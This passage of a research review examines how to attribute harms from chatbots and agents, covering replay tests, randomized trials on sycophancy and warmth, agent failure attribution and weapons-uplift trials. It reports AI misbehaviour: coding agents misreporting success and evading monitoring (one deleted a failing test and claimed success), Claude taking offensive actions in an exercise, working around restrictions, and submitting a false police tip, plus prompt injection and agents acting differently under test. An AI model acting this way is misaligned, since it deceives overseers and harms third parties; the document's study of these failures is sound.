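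| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes | GPT-5.4 in production | Change from new model | Change from new prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | +7.2 | +13.9 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | −2.0 | +21.5 |

For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 accounts for the whole improvement. For emotional reliance, it looks slightly safer than GPT-5.2 on the GPT-5.2 prefixes, and the entire increase is in the last column. That increase doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.4's users were lonelier or more demanding than GPT-5.2's.

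Errors in the replay environment affect the two brackets in opposite directions. Suppose the environment missed a quarter of the hateful replies that GPT-5.4 would have given to the old prefixes. The middle figure should then be 33.5 instead of 25.1. The new model would account for 15.6 of the rise and the new prefixes for 5.5. The total would still be 21.1, but the model would account for most of it instead of the prefixes. A provider can avoid this problem by measuring all the rates in the same replay environment.

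Even then, the second bracket would not be the user's part, because a prefix contains the earlier model's replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose two models have identical users, and every conversation consists of two replies. Model Y flatters the user in 5 per cent of its first replies and model X in 20 per cent. After flattery, either model gives a harmful second reply half the time. Otherwise, either does so 10 per cent of the time. The rates of harmful second replies are

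- r(Y→Y) = 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%
- r(X→Y) = 12%, because X finds the same prefixes and responds to them as Y does
- r(X→X) = 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 10% = 18%

The first bracket is zero and the second is 6 percentage points. All of the added harm comes from X's tendency to flatter people early on, but the calculation attributes all of it to the prefixes.

A provider could also change the two factors in the other order by running the old model on the new model's prefixes. A difference between the two orders would reveal an interaction effect between the model and the prefixes, but in this example the results agree and the mistake remains. Opening messages would be more informative because they contain no replies from either model. If X did equally badly on opening messages from both periods, a change in users would be a less likely explanation. Memory could still carry the older model's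 influence into a new chat, so the provider would have to turn memory off or restrict the comparison to new users.

OpenAI's tests suggest that one model's prefixes are often a reasonable substitute for another's, since prefix error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the figure is an average over ordinary traffic. It may not apply to long delusional conversations, where Mehta and colleagues estimated that the strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself.

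### The answer the user never gave

A replay stops after the new reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In one *DelusionEval* history, a user reminds the chatbot, "I told you originally I would make you feel things". GPT-5.4 replies that this may be "the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replies that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense. The first reply might have drawn the user further in, and the second might have ended the conversation or started an argument.

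Replay can therefore underestimate the value of a safer model. If a firm reply to the third message would have persuaded the user to go to bed, they would never have sent the dangerous request in the tenth, but the replay still includes it. Replay also misses some of the damage a worse model does, because the user never sees its encouragement and so can't respond with a more extreme request.

A model can get credit for handling a problem it would not have caused. Anthropic describes someone who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 held that the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. If a model had given this answer at the start, the user might not have objected, or might have objected differently.

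Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. One reply may be enough to estimate how often ChatGPT produces hateful content, because most conversations are ordinary and the provider wants an average, but it isn't enough to estimate how many people a safer model would have kept out of hospital. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who they would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing people after they have received Claude's advice.

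## What do experiments on people add?

Researchers can test how a system's replies affect users by randomly assigning real people to different systems and comparing how they fare. Because assignment is random, each group will on average bring the same illnesses, beliefs and intentions, including ones that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups therefore comes from the systems or from chance.

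What people write in response to a system counts as part of that system's effect, as it does with simulated users. Researchers also measure outcomes in the people themselves, such as loneliness or willingness to apologise, though mostly through questionnaires.

### Assigned modes and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied how the chatbot communicated (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

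Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever their assigned condition.

Random assignment supports only the null result about mode, because the researchers chose each participant's mode but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, in which case heavy users would be lonelier even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would solve only part of the problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start chatting more. Heavy use might still be harmful, but to find out, researchers would have to influence how much people use the chatbot.

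The null result doesn't rule out small differences between the modes. If the three modes had equal numbers, each had about 327 people. A simple comparison of two modes would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and would often miss a smaller one. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether using one for four weeks is better or worse than not using one.

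### Agreement and criticism

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the replies in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

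Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
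| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest. Willingness to repair fell by about 10 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change was −0.75 to −0.22 points). People presumably know more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, which makes it harder for a chatbot to change their minds.

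In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the sycophantic reply affected their judgement about equally in both cases. The same words from a friend might therefore have done as much damage. AI systems differ from human advisers mainly in how often they give such replies. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

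The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from sycophancy making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. It is also unclear how many live-chat participants owed anyone an apology. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so that people's beliefs had room to change. Standing firm might be the better outcome for someone who had done nothing wrong.

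A task with a known answer avoids this last difficulty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer.

### Trials that last for weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral chatbot that the earlier experiments lacked. In a three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second model call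 to remove validating language from the replies.

People with the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to preferring its advice over that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. Sycophancy had no significant effect on time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, or intellectual humility.

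The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs repeating. It also can't be compared with using no chatbot, because the group without one completed surveys only at the start and end, while the others reported their satisfaction during the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41 per cent of the drop to a narrowing gap between how well people felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt other people did. This explanation is less secure than the drop itself, because the experiment did not control how well understood people felt, and a bad week with friends could both narrow the gap and lower satisfaction.

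A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested whether one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict made them blame the other person more. The sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame or reduce perspective-taking compared with the neutral one. Some of the effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the critical replies, though blaming someone and being unwilling to apologise to them are different outcomes.

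In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth more finely. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to its internal activity. They used five strengths, which produced versions ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Participants can't easily talk a model out of such a change, as they might with a written instruction, so the system stays the same even when a user pushes against it. The researchers also randomly varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or British politics.

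The warmer versions made people more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions, and they were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the warmest model put some people off. Neither warmth nor memory made a detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect of warmth was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, which makes the null results more informative than those of Fang and colleagues.

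People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The political conversations seemed to have helped, while the emotional ones seemed to have made no difference. But they had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

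The trial also looked for people who became sadder to part with the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. About 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that a warm model produced one more case for every 23 people than a cold one, or 4.3 percentage points. Discussing personal matters instead of politics had the same effect. A warm model and personal topics together produced one more case for every 11 people, or 9.1 points, presumably compared with people who had neither.

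The effects of the model and the topic, 4.3 each, add up to nearly the combined effect of 9.1, but this doesn't tell us whether the two factors interact. Each 4.3 is an average over both versions of the other factor. In a balanced experiment, two such averages always add up to the combined effect, even when the factors interact strongly. These averages are the Shapley shares of the combined effect. Detecting an interaction requires the four separate rates.

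An experiment's result can depend as much on the control group's activity as on the chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Some texted another student chosen at random, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the control group played word games, which were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

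### Testing whether vulnerable people react differently

As in the audit of X, an average can hide opposite effects. To test whether a sycophantic system affects vulnerable people differently, researchers can fit

outcome = α + βS + γV + δ(S × V)

where S is 1 for the sycophantic system and 0 for the neutral one, and V is 1 for a vulnerable person and 0 for anyone else. The system changes the outcome by β for an ordinary user and by β + δ for a vulnerable one, so δ is the interaction effect. For the invented table of harm rates at the start, β is 1 and δ is 15.

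Researchers should measure V before the trial begins, because the system might change it. They also need to test δ directly. A significant effect among vulnerable people and a non-significant one among everyone else doesn't show that the effects differ, since one group may have more participants.

Estimating δ takes far more people than estimating the average effect. If a share p of participants is vulnerable, the variance of the estimate of δ is 1/(p(1 − p)) times that of the average effect, which is 4 times when half are vulnerable and 21 times when 5 per cent are. If the groups in the three-week trial were equal in size, the sycophantic and neutral groups had about 680 people in total, and 34 of them would be vulnerable if the share were 5 per cent. δ would then have to be about one standard deviation, five times the average effects the trial found, for the trial to have an 80 per cent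 chance of detecting it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were no larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. These traits vary across the whole sample, so the tests had more power than in this example. But none of the traits is psychosis or mania, and someone in a manic episode is unlikely to join a survey panel and finish 12 scheduled conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy. Their results make it unlikely that only ill people are affected, but ill people could still be affected more than others.

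People also choose which chatbot to use. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6 per cent of 500 people who tried all three styles of chatbot wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If the people most easily harmed by sycophancy are also the most likely to choose a sycophantic chatbot, a trial that assigns chatbots at random will understate the harm to the people who use sycophantic ones by choice.

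### Why rare harms are out of reach

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people suffers some severe harm during a trial with the safer of two systems, and 2 in 10,000 with the other. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. With these risks, n = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000. The trial would need 470,000 people to observe roughly 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

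| Risk with the safer system | Risk with the other system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was large for its kind, but its 2,028 participants would be expected to include only 0.2 cases of a severe harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Even if no participant came to severe harm, the true risk could still be about 15 in 10,000. The null results on average well-being are therefore very little evidence about cases like Ms. A's. Doubling a risk of 1 in 10,000 would hardly change any average, yet it would harm 50,000 more people on a service with 500 million users.

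A large provider could enrol 470,000 users without much difficulty, but it doesn't normally learn which of them end up in hospital. A trial restricted to people at high risk could be much smaller (last row of the table), but these are the people researchers can least justify assigning to the more dangerous system. Researchers can instead measure milder, more common outcomes, such as lost sleep or growing conviction in a false belief, and assume that whatever changes these also changes the severe harm.

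### When researchers can't assign the dangerous system

One alternative is to assign people to a safer system than the one they already use. Half of a group of existing users might keep their usual chatbot while the other half receive a version designed to detect signs of mania and encourage sleep. Nobody would get a riskier system than before, although the researchers would still have to monitor the first half and stop the trial if the benefit became clear. The trial would measure how much harm the safer version prevents compared with the current product. But if people who dislike the cautious chatbot switch to another company's, the trial would measure the effect of offering a safer system. That effect may be much smaller than the effect of using one, and providers may need to know both.

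In an encouragement design, the researchers randomly choose whom to nudge towards or away from using a chatbot, and everyone remains free to decide. This could answer the question about heavy use that Fang and colleagues had to leave open. Suppose that researchers encourage half of a group to stop chatting at midnight. Sixty per cent of them stop, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and they sleep 6 minutes longer on average. If the encouragement affected sleep only by changing who chatted after midnight, the people whose behaviour it changed gained

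6 minutes / (0.60 − 0.20) = 15 minutes

The calculation also assumes that the encouragement led nobody to chat later out of defiance and, more doubtfully, that it affected the outcome only through chatbot use. A message about stopping at midnight might persuade people to put away their phones altogether, and the calculation would then count the effect of everything else on the phone as the chatbot's. The 15-minute figure applies only to people who respond to a nudge, and someone experiencing a delusion may not.

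The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to use AI tools for social and emotional conversations, while the others carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose significantly in the study. A study like this can support the calculation above only if people are assigned at random to receive the encouragement.

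Abrupt model updates can serve as natural experiments, because their dates don't depend on any user's health. One candidate is OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, within days of its release. A before-and-after comparison would credit the rollback with anything else that changed that week, so researchers would want a second group, such as users of another company's chatbot. With invented figures, suppose that delusional messages fell from 30 to 20 per 100,000 among ChatGPT users and from 25 to 23 in the comparison group. The estimated effect is

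(20 − 30) − (23 − 25) = −8 per 100,000

This assumes that without the rollback, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption could be false if news coverage of the sycophancy made ChatGPT users in particular more sceptical. ChatGPT's memory also changed that month, which would make it harder to find a comparison period before the update that is free of other changes.

Taking a system away may also have effects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, described intense loss when the company abruptly changed it. Such grief after a rollback could hide some of the benefit of a less sycophantic model. In addition, an episode of severe illness that began under the sycophantic version might not lead to a hospital admission until weeks later, so admissions could rise just after the system had become safer.

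A provider can avoid several of these problems by releasing or withdrawing an update in stages and choosing at random which users come first. It could then compare users who have the update with users who don't during the same week, when both groups see the same news. The comparison would last only as long as the gap between stages, which should be short if the update is faulty.

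## When an agent does damage, where did it come from?

An agent can do damage directly by sending an email, running a command or submitting a form, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through what a person goes on to believe or do. An agent also works through many steps and reads other people's material as it goes, so the user and the model are no longer the only possible causes.

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to clear old files out of a shared folder, and it deletes a colleague's only copy of a contract. Several causes could leave the same delete command at the end of the log. The worker may have wanted the contract gone. The operator, the company that set up the agent, may have let it delete files without asking for confirmation. A stranger may have planted a line in one of the documents telling any AI that read it to delete the contract. The tool that lists the files may have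 reported the wrong date for the contract. Or the model may have guessed badly even though none of these things had gone wrong.

### Who wanted the harm?

OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, tests agents that operate a computer. *OSGuard* (2026) describes it as covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour. In deliberate misuse, the user asks for something harmful. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read. In misbehaviour, the agent causes harm that nobody intended. These categories sort cases by intention, so harm from an operator's careless permissions or a faulty tool would probably be classed as misbehaviour, although neither problem originates in the model.

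Each kind of harm needs its own baseline. For misuse, the baseline is what the same user could have done without the agent, which is the comparison made in uplift studies. For planted instructions, it is what the agent does when given the same task and document with the planted line removed. For misbehaviour, it might be what another model, or a careful person, would do in the same job.

*OSGuard*, a newer benchmark, points out that many tasks in earlier tests make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. In its own tasks, the user's instruction is innocent and nobody overtly attacks the agent. The danger comes from how the agent acts in the situation it finds. Harm from agents is easier to audit than harm from chatbots in one respect, because an auditor can often check the damage directly. For example, an auditor can look on the disk to see whether a contract file still exists, without using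 a judge model.

The wording of even an innocent request can affect whether an agent causes harm. AutoElicit, a 2026 method that *OSGuard* cites, searches for the smallest changes to an instruction that lead an agent to do harm. If changing a few words is enough, the user's message affected the outcome. But the user couldn't have known which wording was safe, so this is a poor reason to blame them.

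Misbehaviour also happens in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in around 2 per cent of sessions. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests removed one it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. As with chat logs, these rates don't show what caused the misbehaviour. The removed test had been failing, and nobody knows what the agent would have reported if the conversion had succeeded.

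### Taking one input away

*Did the Model Use That?* suggests that the simplest check, asking an agent what influenced it, would give unreliable answers, at least for models answering factual questions. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged this in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 per cent, but it also reported being influenced in 65 per cent of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. When the influence came from an answer key in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions go, GPT-5 acknowledged it in none of eight cases.

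The alternative is to remove the input and run the model again. The researchers generated one answer with the suggestion and four without it. They called the suggestion influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns. They counted three or four matching answers as no influence, and two as inconclusive.

This requires four extra answers for one input and eight for two. A single rerun gave nearly the same result, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential inputs, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers call the 0.97 optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four used to set the label.

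Agents make the problem harder, since their runs are long and can end differently each time. Suppose an agent deletes the contract in 30 per cent of runs, whatever it reads. After one deletion, an auditor removes some harmless document and reruns the task four times. The chance of seeing at most one more deletion is

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.65

An auditor following the four-rerun rule would therefore blame the harmless document about two-thirds of the time. This is regression to the mean again, so the auditor should also rerun the original task unchanged and compare the two deletion rates.

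If removing an input, such as a system prompt or a tool's output, would change the task, the auditor can replace it instead. For example, the auditor could use the same system prompt with an added rule requiring confirmation, or the same file list with the correct date. The result then depends on the replacement chosen, as it would with any baseline.

Anthropic used a substitution of this kind in September 2026 to investigate an incident in which a Claude model had taken offensive action during a cybersecurity exercise. The model might have done so because it believed it was in a simulation, so the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that it was not. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour, at least on that transcript. The exercise also influenced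 the model by instructing it to carry out an attack, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Removing that instruction to test its influence would change the task itself.

Other inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the agent deletes the contract only when it has both a planted instruction and permission to delete without confirmation. Removing either one prevents the damage, so each appears wholly responsible. If two documents contain the same planted instruction, each appears harmless because removing it alone changes nothing, and the auditor has to remove both to find the cause. Five inputs can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so running each combination four times would take 128 runs. It may be more practical to group the inputs by who supplied them, which is usually what a dispute over responsibility depends on.

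### Which step was decisive?

A developer who wants to prevent a repeat also needs to know where the run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step only carries out a decision made one step earlier.

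Judge models are bad at finding such steps by reading the log. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 per cent on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs. *FALAT* (2026) has the judge argue for and against each step near the suspected error, then answer whether correcting only that step would have made the final answer right. That is the right question, but the judge's answer is still an opinion, because the agent isn't rerun with the step corrected.

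Other methods actually rerun the steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with an alternative, reruns the later steps and looks for replacements that turn failure into success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where the ideal action would have turned failure into success, and holds the agent that took that step responsible. This definition assumes that somebody knows the ideal action at every step.

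Shah's method does not require an ideal action. It keeps the run up to a chosen step, has the same model decide again from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. Each rerun also redoes every later step, so redoing an early, irrelevant step can appear to help. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome.

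The earliest and latest rules can give different answers for the same run. One of Shah's tests is an artificial process that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when rerun. Rerunning both steps gives a bad outcome in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of reruns, a fall of 91 points if the observed failure counts as 100 per cent. Keeping the first mistake and rerunning only the second step gives 30 per cent, a fall of 70 points. The earliest rule identifies the first step and the latest rule the second, so if different agents took those steps, the choice of rule would decide which agent got the blame.

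The two falls also add up to 161 points, although there were only 91 to explain. The Shapley value for each of the two steps is 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. It also found the pivotal step in a simpler test. The results are encouraging, but Shah had built the causes into the tests, so he knew the answers in advance. These results aren't comparable with the judges' 14 per cent, which comes from failed runs of language-model agents.

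Asking the same model to decide again can also miss the model's part in the harm. If the agent obeys the hidden instruction every time, the refund goes out in every rerun and the decision seems to have had no effect, even though another model might have ignored the instruction. To measure the model's part, the auditor has to switch to a different model from that step onward, which Shah's program also allows. More generally, testing each possible source of harm requires a different change.

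| Possible source | What the auditor changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The wording or scope of the request | A reworded request may be a different task |
| The operator's setup | One permission or standing instruction | The agent may need it to finish the job |
| A third party's planted text | The planted sentence, leaving the rest of the page | Another copy may remain elsewhere |
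| A tool failure | The faulty result | Someone has to know the correct one |
| The model's choice | The model, from a chosen step onward | The new model inherits steps it didn't take |

### Rerunning a task without repeating the damage

An auditor who reruns a deletion with working tools may delete something else. Shah avoids this by using mock tools and does not cover real tools with side effects. Companies that want to test agents on real work need a more convincing substitute for real tools, because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation.

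Williams and colleagues extended OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, to this kind of work. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued the sessions, while GPT-5.4 played the tools and made up the result that each call would have returned. To make these results more realistic, the researchers gave the tool simulator four aids:

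- the original session, including its tool results
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another GPT-5.4 model then saw the real and simulated continuations in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated reruns of its own sessions and in real use.

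The 49.5 per cent figure applies to one discriminator, after the researchers had spent eight rounds adjusting the discriminator's and simulator's prompts against each other. A different model might still notice a difference. A bigger concern for finding causes is that the original session is a less useful guide when the new run departs substantially from it. An auditor most needs those runs to be accurate, because a change that prevents the damage will often lead the agent to do things the log doesn't cover.

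The simulated tools also have to fail realistically. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misbehaviour, and the simulator can use the original session to reproduce a lost connection or a brief outage. If the simulated tools always worked, an agent that behaves badly only when something breaks would appear safe.

Staged tasks can also lead auditors to overestimate how often agents misbehave in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective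 was correct. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the objective.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

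Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Nobody asked for a false tip, and the published accounts mention no planted instruction or tool failure. But the task made a false tip likely, because the obvious thing to do on a page that collects tips is to send one, and any tip from a model with no information about the case would be false. Because the pages were selected at random, nobody had checked whether a made-up submission would be harmless on a given page.

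The environment let the model act on a bad idea, because the model was working on the live website and could submit the form. On a copy of the site, the tip would have reached nobody. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which would have stopped the tip whatever the model chose to do.

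The model could instead have looked up a case, or filled in the form without sending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The company attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction that prevents it from completing a task. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the Philadelphia tip, since the public account mentions no such restriction.

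An auditor could separate these contributions by rerunning the task many times on a copy of the website. Running other models on the original task would show how unusual Haiku's choice was. Giving Haiku the same task with an added instruction not to submit anything would show how much depended on the wording. Fortune reports that in a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model was told to stop there, clearer wording might not have been enough in Philadelphia either.

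The result would also depend on which outcome the auditor counted. The tip did almost no damage because it was marked as spam, which had nothing to do with the task or any caution by the model. If it had reached detectives, the same act could have wasted their time or raised a family's hopes.

Anthropic wrote the task, trained the model and gave it access to the web, so separating these causes matters here mainly for deciding what to fix. The company has restricted the access and says it is also changing its training. With a commercial agent, a customer might have written the task, while one company supplied the browser and another the model. Each could have correctly said that the tip would not have been sent without the other two.

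## How much does AI add for someone who already intends harm?

Some users set out to make a weapon or break into a network. These users bring the intent, and the auditor measures how much further they get with the AI system than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. In a standard trial, two similar groups attempt a task that stands in for the real crime, one with the system and the other with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label "uplift study" because the label doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity the study estimates.

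In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run, as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the marginal risk, judge how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainty.

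Marginal risk depends on the uplift a model gives on a task, how many people try, and what defences they meet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial to be accompanied by only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### What the trials found

Some of the best evidence comes from four studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together model the making of a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*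 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the British government, people tried to break into practice systems. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people were asked to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans.

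| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Internet, with or without mid-2025 models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet, with or without mostly mid-2025 models | Accuracy of over 17% with AI, about 5% without (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
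| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | 2025 models or no AI | On the easiest attack, 18 points more success for novices and 5 for technical users; results generally not significant |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | A pre-release model or a search engine | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of no effect than its headline result suggests. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the interval for AI's effect runs from a fall of about three-quarters to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further on 21 of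 the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

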